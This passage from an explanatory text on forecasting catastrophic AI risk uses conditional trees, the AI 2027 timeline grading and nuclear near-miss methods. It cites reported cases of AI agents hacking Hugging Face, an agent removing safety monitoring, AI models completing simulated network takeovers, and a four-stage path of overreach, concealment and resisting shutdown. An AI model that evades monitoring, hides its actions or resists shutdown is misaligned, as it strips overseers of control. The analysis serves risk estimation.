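### Finding questions that would change minds

For rare outcomes, likelihoods such as the 0.6 and 0.2 above are usually people's estimates. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which questions about AI would most change people's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute carried out the work from May 2022 to October 2023.

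The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). They recruited the experts through funders and acquaintances, and did not claim that the sample was representative. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, which was the "ultimate question". The interviewee then named events that would shift this estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely, either on their own or given an earlier event in the tree. The result was a conditional tree, a simplified Bayesian network in which each node is an event and each link gives the factor by which that event changes the probability of the next.

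The team used the interviews to write 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it happened or didn't. These estimates gave each question a *value of information*, the average size of the update its answer would cause. A question about a rare event scores low even if the event would change someone's mind completely.

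The researchers express the result as the share of uncertainty that the answer would remove. One of several ways to calculate this share measures uncertainty as p(1 − p). In the worked example, uncertainty about fast progress starts at 0.21 and averages 0.178 after the milestone resolves, so the question removes about 15% of it. By contrast, an event with a 2% chance under the fast hypothesis and a 0.02% chance under the slow one would raise the probability of the fast hypothesis from 0.30 to 0.98, but it is so unlikely that a question about it removes only about 1.3% of the uncertainty.

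For comparison, the institute took ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Of the 13 interview questions that it compared with them, nine scored higher than all ten. These were the best of each kind:

| Questions from interviews | Uncertainty removed | Popular platform questions | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
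| AI restricts many people's basic freedoms | 3.55% | A long-running Turing test bet | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| An AI seeks power and its developers try to disable it | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference between the two sources was not statistically significant. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, which don't choose questions for their bearing on extinction. Still, a forecaster who tracks only popular questions would learn very little about extinction risk. Even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty.

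These scores measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, and some of their answers took them less than a minute. Nobody yet knows whether they will update as they said they would. The institute proposes to check once the questions start resolving in 2030.

The question on power-seeking is the closest to the four-stage path, and it shows how hard such criteria are to write. Its short form resolves positively if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost above $5 million, after it has hacked systems, acquired significant resources or spread copies of itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face certainly hacked, but it is unclear whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling an AI if the model they run on stays in service. The question on basic freedoms, by contrast, may be too easy to satisfy. Any of several conditions would be enough,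 including AI systems legally restricting more than 5% of a country's citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year. Government-approved automated tenant screening might meet that condition without bringing anyone closer to extinction.

Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about which questions mattered, though the samples are too small to be sure. Superforecasters gave more weight to concrete harms, while experts gave more to advanced capabilities and to whether alignment had succeeded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found a similar split between people sceptical of the risk and people concerned about it. Theoretical arguments did little to change the sceptics' views, but a real demonstration of dangerous capabilities would change them. If years passed without one, the concerned group would worry less. A public list of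 milestones should therefore include some that each side has agreed in advance to take seriously.

*Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting platform Metaculus, lets anyone answer the ultimate question about extinction, four of the most informative indicators, and a pair of conditional questions linking each indicator to extinction. These links don't show how the indicators affect one another. Someone who multiplied the updates for large-scale deaths and for power-seeking would count the same disaster twice if one AI system had caused both. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's whole model and entering one's own probabilities, since people find it easier to correct a flawed model than to build one. This would at least make the links between milestones explicit.

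### Grading AI 2027

A forecaster can write out a whole future, rather than a list of separate questions, and measure how quickly reality follows it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding by the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the quantitative predictions by pace, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace for 2025 was about 0.65.

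The group turns a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace.

Counting from 2025.25 (April 2025), a pace of 75% moves full coding automation from 2027.0 to 2025.25 + 1.75/0.75 = 2027.58, or about the beginning of August 2027.

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
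| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

These dates assume that the pace never changes. In February the group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. With that adjustment, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead of from late 2027 to mid-2029.

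A single pace has to combine very different predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The mean pace across all 15 is therefore 75% and the median is 84%, whereas averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. The group prefers categories because it considers computing power less central than what AI systems can do. That is a sensible reason, but the choice can shift the forecast for full coding automation by 11 months, from May 2027 at a pace of 84% to April 2028 at 58%.

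A wrong starting value can also hide real progress. *AI 2027* forecast how much AI would speed up AI research, and progress on that measure looked very slow, with a score of 17%. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors attributes this mostly to a revised view of how large the speed-up was, rather than how fast it was growing. When the group wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, so measuring from that original value shows almost none of the year's real progress.

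Time horizons were either on pace or well behind, depending on which trajectory is treated as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the speed of a typical trajectory from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the speed of the trajectory on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, with about 75% as the working figure. The AI Futures Project had meanwhile dropped some old predictions from the set. Dropping the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which reality had fallen far behind, would raise the estimate, while dropping the late-2025 predictions about computing power may have lowered it. So the rise from 65% to 75% can't be attributed simply to AI speeding up. Naam, using his figures from inside OpenAI and Google, would give a lower estimate, because a pace based on real research tasks would be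 lower than one based on benchmarks.

### Why a pace is not a probability

A pace of 75% measures how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, not how likely the scenario is. Events could move at exactly the scenario's speed and still differ from it in every detail that matters for safety. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the probability of the particular goals its AI systems end up with at perhaps 10% or 20%, because "anything you say individually will be unlikely."

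Knowing the pace also does little to narrow the uncertainty about dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had all seen the same grading. Their forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
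| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Under that assumption, Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 means a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by then. Someone who sees a 30% chance that a deliberate slowdown delays it past that date would lower the 50% to 35%.

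Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue each led to about the same date, and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. He then added the 75% pace as a further method, which moved his forecast a month earlier. But these methods rely on overlapping evidence. Time horizons and revenue are used both in the grading and as separate methods, and Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three extrapolations himself. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Under the rule for a second milestone, agreement among such methods should get a likelihood ratio not much above 1.

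### An observation the model had nearly ruled out

Three months later the group moved its forecasts much further, mainly because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derived from this a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under even the most aggressive version of the group's August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. All the authors now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

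An observation that had a 4% probability under a model is a good reason to doubt that model if another model predicted it better. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance to a rival model under which a speed-up of 1.7 times had a 40% probability. Observing that speed-up would raise the rival's probability to 53%.

However, the group observed only METR's estimate of the speed-up, which outsiders can't check because of Anthropic's redactions. As an invented example, suppose METR would report roughly a doubling 60% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7 times, and 20% of the time if it were smaller. The likelihood ratio would then be 3, and a 4% prior that the speed-up was at least 1.7 times would rise only to 11%. The authors do write "if they're right", but one of their main methods keeps only the model runs that match METR's estimate, which amounts to treating it as correct.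 That method gives a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May as well makes the prediction later again, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than most of the surviving runs had implied.

Zvi raises a different objection in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal pace, and thinks much of the shift was people making updates they should have made months earlier. If he is right, someone who had believed the companies should have changed their forecast little in November. Zvi puts the chance that human researchers are replaced in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, below the group's new forecast. A neutral forecaster should probably have updated earlier than the group did, but by less in response to METR's report alone.

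### Panels and platforms

Large panels have made the opposite error on time horizons, underestimating how fast they would grow. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters predicted that the best 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. By 8 May it had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. If it keeps doubling every 4.2 months, the rate estimated by the UK AI Security Institute, it would have passed 3.4 hours about 17 days later and would reach about 11 hours by the end of the year. The panel's figure would be right only if growth had almost stopped in May.

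The panel has since raised its expectations of AI's impact by 2040, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), which compares a survey between 20 April and 11 May with one in the summer of 2025.

A panel can overestimate AI on one measure and underestimate it on another. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. The same respondents predicted AI companies' combined revenue at only about half the actual figure. Raising the panel's other forecasts just because it had underestimated the time horizon would have made its SWE-bench forecast worse.

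The Metaculus community's median date for the first "weakly general" AI moved later over a period in which benchmark scores rose. These two trends can be consistent. If the hazard rate h is constant, the median wait is always ln 2 / h, so a milestone that forecasters expect in two years is still two years away after an uneventful year. If they are also unsure of the rate, a year without the milestone makes the slower hypotheses more likely, and the expected date moves back by more than a year. Rising scores bring the date forward only if they outweigh this effect, which they can't do for a forecaster who doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards general AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still give a late date for human-level AI.

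The resolution criteria probably contribute as well. The question asks for a single system that passes a demanding kind of Turing test, resolves ambiguous pronouns, does well on the math section of a US college entrance exam, and learns to explore all the rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s video game, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. If the video game is the last criterion to be met, faster progress on the exam won't make the question resolve sooner. Someone also has to run all the tests on one system and publish the results. Developers have little commercial reason to do this, so the question could stay open long after companies are using systems that most people would call general.

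## Combining stages treated as independent

The Metaculus question on weakly general AI resolves only when a single system has met all of the criteria, so the probability of that happening can't exceed the probability of meeting the hardest criterion. Similarly, a pathway is at most as likely as its least likely stage, and usually much less likely. Forecasters estimate the probability of the whole path by multiplying the probabilities of its stages, and the simplest version of this calculation treats the stages as independent.

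### The product rule

By the definition of conditional probability, the probability that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B | A). Repeating this step for the four-stage path gives

P(all four stages) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × P(4 | 1, 2 and 3).

This formula is always true, but every factor after the first is hard to estimate because the estimate requires cases that have already completed the earlier stages. Stages are independent if completing some of them doesn't change the probability of completing the others. A forecaster who assumes independence can drop the conditions, estimate each stage from whatever data exist on it, and multiply the results. If n stages all have the same probability p, the product is pⁿ.

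Such products shrink quickly. Four stages at 90% each give 66%, and 32 stages at 90% give 3.4%.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, and publishes both how far they get and how often they finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the attack as 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker must steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally copy sensitive data out of a protected database.

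Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps but didn't finish any of its ten runs. An average of 16 is compatible with any completion rate from zero to 50%. The rate would be zero if an obstacle at step 17 stopped every run, and 50% if half the runs failed at the first step and the rest finished. If the steps were independent and equally likely to succeed, an average of 16 would imply a 95.3% chance of success at each step and a completion rate of 22%. The average share of steps completed is therefore an upper limit on the completion rate and a poor estimate of it.

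Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten runs. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished in six of ten. If the 32 steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, a completion rate of c implies a success rate of c^(1/32) per step.

| Version of Mythos Preview | Runs finished | Success per step | Failure per step | Predicted completion of a 64-step attack |
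|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 10 | 96.3% | 3.7% | 9% |
| Later | 6 of 10 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 36% |

On this model, a gain of 2.1 percentage points per step doubled the completion rate. Success per step was already close to 100%, so this gain cut the failure rate per step by more than half. A test of single steps could easily miss such an improvement, since a tester would need about 900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

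The improvement itself may be due to chance, though. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more completions would still occur about a quarter of the time.

The per-step figures also average over steps that probably differ a lot in difficulty. A completion rate of 30% could come from 31 steps at 99% and a single step at 41%. Perfecting the 31 easy steps would raise completion only to 41%, whereas doubling success on the hard step would raise it to 60%. Based on the published averages, the first version completed a mean of about 18 steps in the seven runs it didn't finish, compared with about 12 expected if every step were equally hard. The main obstacles may therefore come late in the attack, although seven runs are too few to be sure.

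Failure at one stage can also leave a model's ability at later stages untested. AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, but got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI couldn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The later version finished three of ten runs.

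The steps of an attack aren't independent. A password stolen early may give access to several machines later, and a model that misreads the network at the start may carry the mistake through the whole attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing tasks separately underestimates the operational risk, but the failures it describes would make such tests overestimate that risk.

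Success rates from separate tests can also be too low. The first version of Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level single tasks. If every step of the attack were that hard, and the steps were independent, the model would complete the attack in about one run in 24,000. Most of the steps must be far easier than those tasks, so a forecaster can't simply use the success rate from the nearest available benchmark.

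Defences would also change the inputs. The simulated network had no defences, and the models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. If defenders had a 2% chance of stopping the attacker at each step, independently of the other steps, the later version's completion rate would fall from 60% to 31%.

### How nuclear regulators analyse near misses

AISI can check a product of step probabilities against completed attacks. Nuclear engineers have hardly any completed accidents, so they developed a way to estimate accident rates from incomplete ones, called precursors. In 1978 a committee that had reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended analysing real precursors with the study's methods. NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, as Sattison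 (2004) recounts in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*.

The main tool is an event tree. It starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of outside electricity, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the paths that end in core damage. For a real event, the analyst treats the failures that happened as certain and uses estimated failure probabilities for the remaining safety systems. The result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that an event like this one would have ended in core damage.

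Sometimes a safety system is out of order but no event requires it during that time. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A generator that was out for three months adds more to that probability than one that was out for a day.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) uses three thresholds. An event or fault is generally a precursor if its value is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. It is an "important" precursor from 10⁻⁴ and a "significant" one from 10⁻³, and NRC reports the significant ones to Congress. For events that begin with something going wrong, such as a reactor trip (an emergency shutdown), the lowest threshold is instead the plant's own value for an unrecoverable loss of its normal cooling, if that is above 10⁻⁶. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025)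 gives the example of a transformer fire at the Waterford plant. The fire's value was 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so it didn't count as a precursor.

### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a line of violent thunderstorms cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa while the reactor was running at 82% power. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) put the conditional core damage probability at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250. The event was the first precursor above 10⁻⁴ that the NRC had identified since 2012.

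In a notice to plant operators, NRC (2021) attributed most of the risk to the combined failure of both emergency diesel generators and both systems that pump cooling water into the reactor at high pressure. None of these emergency systems failed, and NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* notes that inspectors found no violations. The risk estimate is still well above zero because the same storm could have ended differently.

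One assumption made a large difference. Beyond Nuclear's *Fukushima 10 years later*, a page from an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes a comment by Lyman that the probability would have been nearly 1% without credit for portable backup equipment. The two figures imply that this equipment would have failed about 8% of the time. A simplified version of the calculation, with invented values for the first two barriers, looks like this:

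| Barrier | Probability that it fails | Probability that all barriers so far fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both diesel generators | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both high-pressure cooling systems | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Portable backup equipment | 0.08 | 0.0008 |

NRC's actual model adds up many such paths. It also doesn't require the barriers to be independent, because each branch's probability can depend on what has already failed. The simplified table is valid only if its second and third values are conditional on the failures above them. If the analyst took those values from routine tests of each system alone, the result would be too low whenever a single cause, such as flooding, could disable several systems.

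### From near misses to an accident rate

To estimate how often accidents happen, analysts add up the values for all precursors and divide by the total operating time of all reactors:

accident rate ≈ sum of precursor probabilities / reactor-years.

For their first report, published in 1982, analysts selected 169 precursors from about 19,400 event reports covering 1969 to 1979. Sattison gives the resulting estimate as 2.3 × 10⁻³ cases of severe core damage per reactor-year, or about one per 435 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had put the rate of core melt at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one per 20,000. Severe core damage includes more than core melt, but this is unlikely to account for the 46-fold gap.

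NRC's list of significant precursors allows a rough check. The probabilities of core damage for its 41 entries from 1969 to 1979 add up to about 1.0, so we would expect roughly one core-damage accident in that period. There was one, at Three Mile Island, which NRC leaves off the list because the core was damaged.

The precursor estimate gives a 37% chance of exactly one accident in 435 reactor-years, and the Reactor Safety Study's rate gives about 2%, so the likelihood ratio is 17 in favour of the precursor estimate. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the analysts built their event trees after Three Mile Island, when they already knew what a serious accident looked like.

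Two events make up 70% of the sum. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks, has a value of 0.4. A 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco, where faulty readings misled operators into delaying emergency cooling, has a value of 0.3. An error in either value would have noticeably changed the estimated rate for the whole industry. Risk is similarly concentrated in the NRC's data for 2015 to 2024, where two of the 74 precursors account for about 65% of the total, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of overall risk.

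The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was only 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, a 14-fold drop. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems, added protection and less coupling between failures. But the earlier decade included two near-disasters, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, and the two later years had none, so the periods are hard to compare. Without those two events, the earlier rate would have been about 7 × 10⁻⁴ and the drop only about fourfold.

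Later experience fits the lower estimate better. US plants have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another case of severe core damage. At the first report's rate, there would have been about nine. Either reactors became much safer, as the NRC believes, or the first estimate was too high.

Reviewers raised other objections at the time. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984) reports that the industry objected to the standardised event trees, which ignored features of individual plants that would have made some events less serious. Others criticised the lack of any uncertainty estimate and the mixing of actual statistics with conditional probabilities. In its foreword, an NRC official called for "great caution" because severe events were so rare.

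### Counting the same risk twice

Another criticism is that the sum can count the same accident path twice. Suppose core damage requires both a loss of outside power and a broken generator. Power fails once every ten years on average, and the generator is broken 2% of the time. The true accident rate is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002 a year, which gives 0.2 expected accidents in 100 reactor-years.

In those 100 years, power fails ten times. Each failure adds 0.02 to the sum, which gives the correct total of 0.2. But the generator is also broken for two of the 100 years, and analysts count those periods as precursors too. At 0.1 power failures a year, those periods add another 0.2, which brings the sum to 0.4, twice the true value.

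One correction is to assign each path to only one kind of precursor, for example by counting power failures and ignoring broken generators. This gives the right total but discards half the evidence. Another is to keep both kinds and divide by the number of ways a precursor can enter the path, which is two here. An analyst can also avoid double counting by using the record only to estimate the inputs (ten power failures in 100 years, a generator broken for two of them) and then calculating the tree once. However, an event in which several systems failed together may reveal a connection that the tree lacks, and averaging the failures into separate rates would hide it.

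NRC has a procedure for avoiding a related error. Its plant models already include the average chance that a generator is out for maintenance, about 1.5%. Suppose one generator couldn't have run for 15 days, and the backup generator was out for maintenance for seven of them. At the average rate, the two outages would overlap for only about five hours, not seven days. (NRC's own example gives 2.5 hours, apparently because it multiplies by seven days instead of 15.) But an analyst who added the seven days on top of the average would count some maintenance twice. NRC therefore has the analyst split the period in two, treat maintenance as impossible for eight days and certain for seven, and add the results.

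Other features of the method lower the total. The sum excludes events below the threshold, however many there are. NRC also thinks its precursor counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low, because analysts then tended to ignore the failure of a single system if a backup was available. But the analysts' simplified calculations may have overstated the risk of some events.

### Stages that nobody has observed

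Event trees need a probability for every branch, including those where no failure has occurred. For these, the forecaster can calculate an upper bound or combine the absence of failures with a prior estimate.

The bound is the rule of three, which gave the ceiling for Anthropic's test runs. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

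p ≈ 3/n.

For Opus 4.6, which finished none of its ten runs, the approximation gives an upper bound of 30% and the exact formula gives 26%. The bound applies only to that model under those test conditions. Mythos Preview then finished 30% of its runs and its later version finished 60%, which is consistent with the bound but shows how little it helps predict the next model's results.

The alternative is a Beta prior, a distribution over possible values of p with two parameters, a and b. These work roughly like imaginary earlier trials in which the event happened a times and failed to happen b times. After s events in n real trials, the average estimate is

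(a + s) / (a + b + n).

The table shows what three priors give when the event never happens.

| Prior | Estimate with no trials | After 0 in 10 | After 0 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all values equally likely | 50% | 8.3% | 0.10% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), more weight near 0 and 1 | 50% | 4.5% | 0.05% |
| Beta(1, 99), the event is probably rare | 1% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

The choice of prior changes the estimate by at most a factor of two after 1,000 trials, but by a factor of nine after ten trials. Stage 4 of the four-stage path has no trials, so its estimate is just the prior.

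Priors that look neutral for single stages can also give strange results for a whole path. If a forecaster assigns Beta(1, 1) to each of four unobserved stages and treats them as independent, the path has a probability of 1/16. Splitting every stage in two and giving each new stage the same prior lowers that probability to 1/256, even though the forecaster has learned nothing. It is safer to start with a prior for the whole path and check that the stage estimates agree with it.

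The rule of three can mislead when applied to METR's chart of 44 incidents. Since none of them involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase logs, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/44, or about 7%, on the share of incidents that do. That bound assumes the 44 were drawn independently and at random from all incidents, but METR selected them.

Concealment makes the bound even less reliable. If incidents with disabled monitors or erased logs were one-tenth as likely as others to be found and charted, finding none would be compatible with a true share of about 40%. The 44 incidents also involve related models from a handful of companies. If they carried only as much information as 15 independent incidents, the bound would be 20% even without concealment.

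Even a valid bound would have applied only to the systems and conditions the sample covered. The OpenAI agent that removed safety monitoring during a coding task became known in October, months after the June copy of the chart. One case doesn't disprove a bound of 7%, but it shows that a current model was already capable of the behaviour missing from the chart.

### What near-miss analysis of AI would require

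Applying the nuclear method to the Hugging Face attack requires estimating the probability that the remaining barriers would also have failed. Most of the agents stopped for unknown reasons, so an analyst would have to estimate how often a similar group would have kept going, stayed hidden and then withstood a shutdown. One analyst might say 1 time in 10 and another 1 in 10,000. Little evidence exists to choose between them, so the final figure would depend mostly on the analyst's guess.

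Nuclear analysts have better evidence for such branches because operators test their equipment regularly. They can also draw on decades of work on event trees. Even so, in 1990 the NRC's analysts identified 28 precursors, plus 53 other potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or for which there was too little information. Sattison warns that a risk model may be inadequate if analysts can't map a noteworthy event onto it. For AI, Touzet and colleagues leave to future work a validated way of translating laboratory results into real-world risk. They also find that published estimates tend to overlook dependencies between events, a problem that newer AI risk models try to address.

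A second gap is the lack of data on exposure. Reactor-years are easy to count, but nobody publishes how many hours AI agents run with internet access and weak monitoring. If the precursor probabilities for a year add up to 0.01, the risk per hour is a thousand times higher with a million hours of exposure than with a billion. Without knowing the hours, a forecaster could still use 0.01 as an estimate for that year, but couldn't say whether agents were becoming safer or how the risk would change with wider use.

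The sum depends on complete reporting. US law requires nuclear plants to report specified failures, NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, and the penalties for hiding a failure are severe. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". NRC screened out 141 of the 165 reports from 2024 and found nine precursors among the rest. It found a tenth, which no report had covered, through an inspection. AI forecasters rely instead on users' posts, voluntary disclosures and investigations that companies can withdraw from. Because a few severe events can dominate the total, missing one of them matters more than missing many minor ones.

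Companies could measure some of the missing probabilities without waiting for incidents. If a developer ran 300 independent shutdown drills on agents instructed to resist, and every shutdown worked, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 1% per drill. This result would apply only to those agents and the tactics they tried. It would also cover only one barrier. Multiplying its failure rate by rates measured separately for the other barriers would understate the risk if several could fail at once for the same reason, such as weak monitoring.

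## Combining stages that depend on one another

Weak monitoring makes it easier for an agent to conceal an overreach and to keep running unnoticed. It is a *shared cause*, a factor that changes the probability of several stages at once. Multiplying separate estimates for such stages can make the probability of completing the path seem several times too low, even when the path has only four stages.

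### The chain rule and the bounds

The exact formula given earlier for the four-stage path is an instance of the *chain rule*. For n stages,

P(all n) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(n | 1, …, n − 1).

The rule holds in any order, so a forecaster can start with whichever stage has the best data.

Often, though, forecasters have only *marginal* probabilities. A stage's marginal probability is how likely it is overall, without knowing whether the other stages have happened. Marginal probabilities don't determine the probability of the whole path, but they do limit it:

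max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n) ≤ the smallest p.

The chance that every stage succeeds is at most the chance of the least likely stage, and at least 100% minus the sum of the stages' chances of failure. If four stages each have a 90% chance of success, each fails 10% of the time, so at least one fails in at most 40% of cases and all four succeed in at least 60%.

If four stages each have a probability of 0.3, the path's probability can be anything from 0 to 0.3. Independence gives 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, which is near the bottom of that range. If each stage has a probability of 0.9, the range is 0.6 to 0.9 and independence gives 0.66. Dependence matters much less when every stage is likely. On paths to rare disasters, where some stages are unlikely, it can change the estimate by more than an order of magnitude.

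### A shared cause worked in full

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether AI companies' safeguards are generally weak or strong and considers both equally likely. If they are weak, every stage has a probability of 0.55. If they are strong, every stage has a probability of 0.05. Once the state of the safeguards is fixed, the stages are independent. Each stage still has a marginal probability of 0.3, the average of 0.55 and 0.05, but the probability of the whole path is

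½ × 0.55⁴ + ½ × 0.05⁴ = ½ × 0.0915 + ½ × 0.000006 = 0.046.

This is 5.6 times the figure obtained by assuming the stages are independent, and nearly all of it comes from the worlds with weak safeguards. A forecaster who averages before multiplying uses 0.3 for every stage, which is wrong in both kinds of world.

The chain rule gives the same answer one stage at a time.

| Stage | Probability given the earlier stages | Probability of the path so far | Probability that safeguards are weak, once this stage is complete |
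|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 0.508 | 0.153 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.546 | 0.083 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 0.046 | above 0.999 |

Stage 1 is eleven times as likely with weak safeguards as with strong ones, so if it has been completed, the safeguards are very probably weak. That raises the probability of stage 2 from 0.30 to 0.51, even though stage 1 does not cause stage 2.

The correlation between stages needn't be high to have a large effect. In the next table, every stage has a marginal probability of 0.3. The two kinds of world are equally likely in every row except the last, where all stages succeed in 30% of worlds and all fail in the rest.

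| Stage probability in the two kinds of world | Correlation between any two stages | Probability of all four | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.008 | 1 |
| 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 1.7 |
| 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.031 | 3.9 |
| 0.55 and 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.046 | 5.6 |
| 0.60 and 0 | 0.43 | 0.065 | 8 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 37 |

The error also grows with the number of stages. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.05, the true figure is 1.7 times the figure calculated by assuming independence when there are two stages, and 19 times when there are six.

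### What a single incident teaches

In this example, the probability that an agent completes stages 2, 3 and 4 is 0.083 before any incident and 0.153 once it has completed stage 1. If the stages were independent, each with a known probability of 0.3, the figure would be 0.027 in both cases. Someone who assumes independence therefore can't learn anything about the later stages from an incident of overreach.

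Now suppose the agent completes stage 1 but fails at stage 2, because it doesn't conceal what it did. The attempt ends there, but it is still evidence about the safeguards the next agent will face. Completing stage 1 has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.05, or 11, in favour of weak safeguards. Failing at stage 2 has a ratio of 0.45/0.95, or 0.47. Their product is 5.2, so the probability of weak safeguards rises from 0.50 to 0.84.

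| Result of one attempt | Probability of weak safeguards | Probability that the next attempt completes the path |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt yet | 0.50 | 0.046 |
| Fails at stage 1 | 0.32 | 0.029 |
| Completes stage 1, fails at stage 2 | 0.84 | 0.077 |
| Completes stages 1 and 2 | 0.99 | 0.091 |

The failure at stage 2 is reassuring taken alone, but the incident as a whole is bad news.

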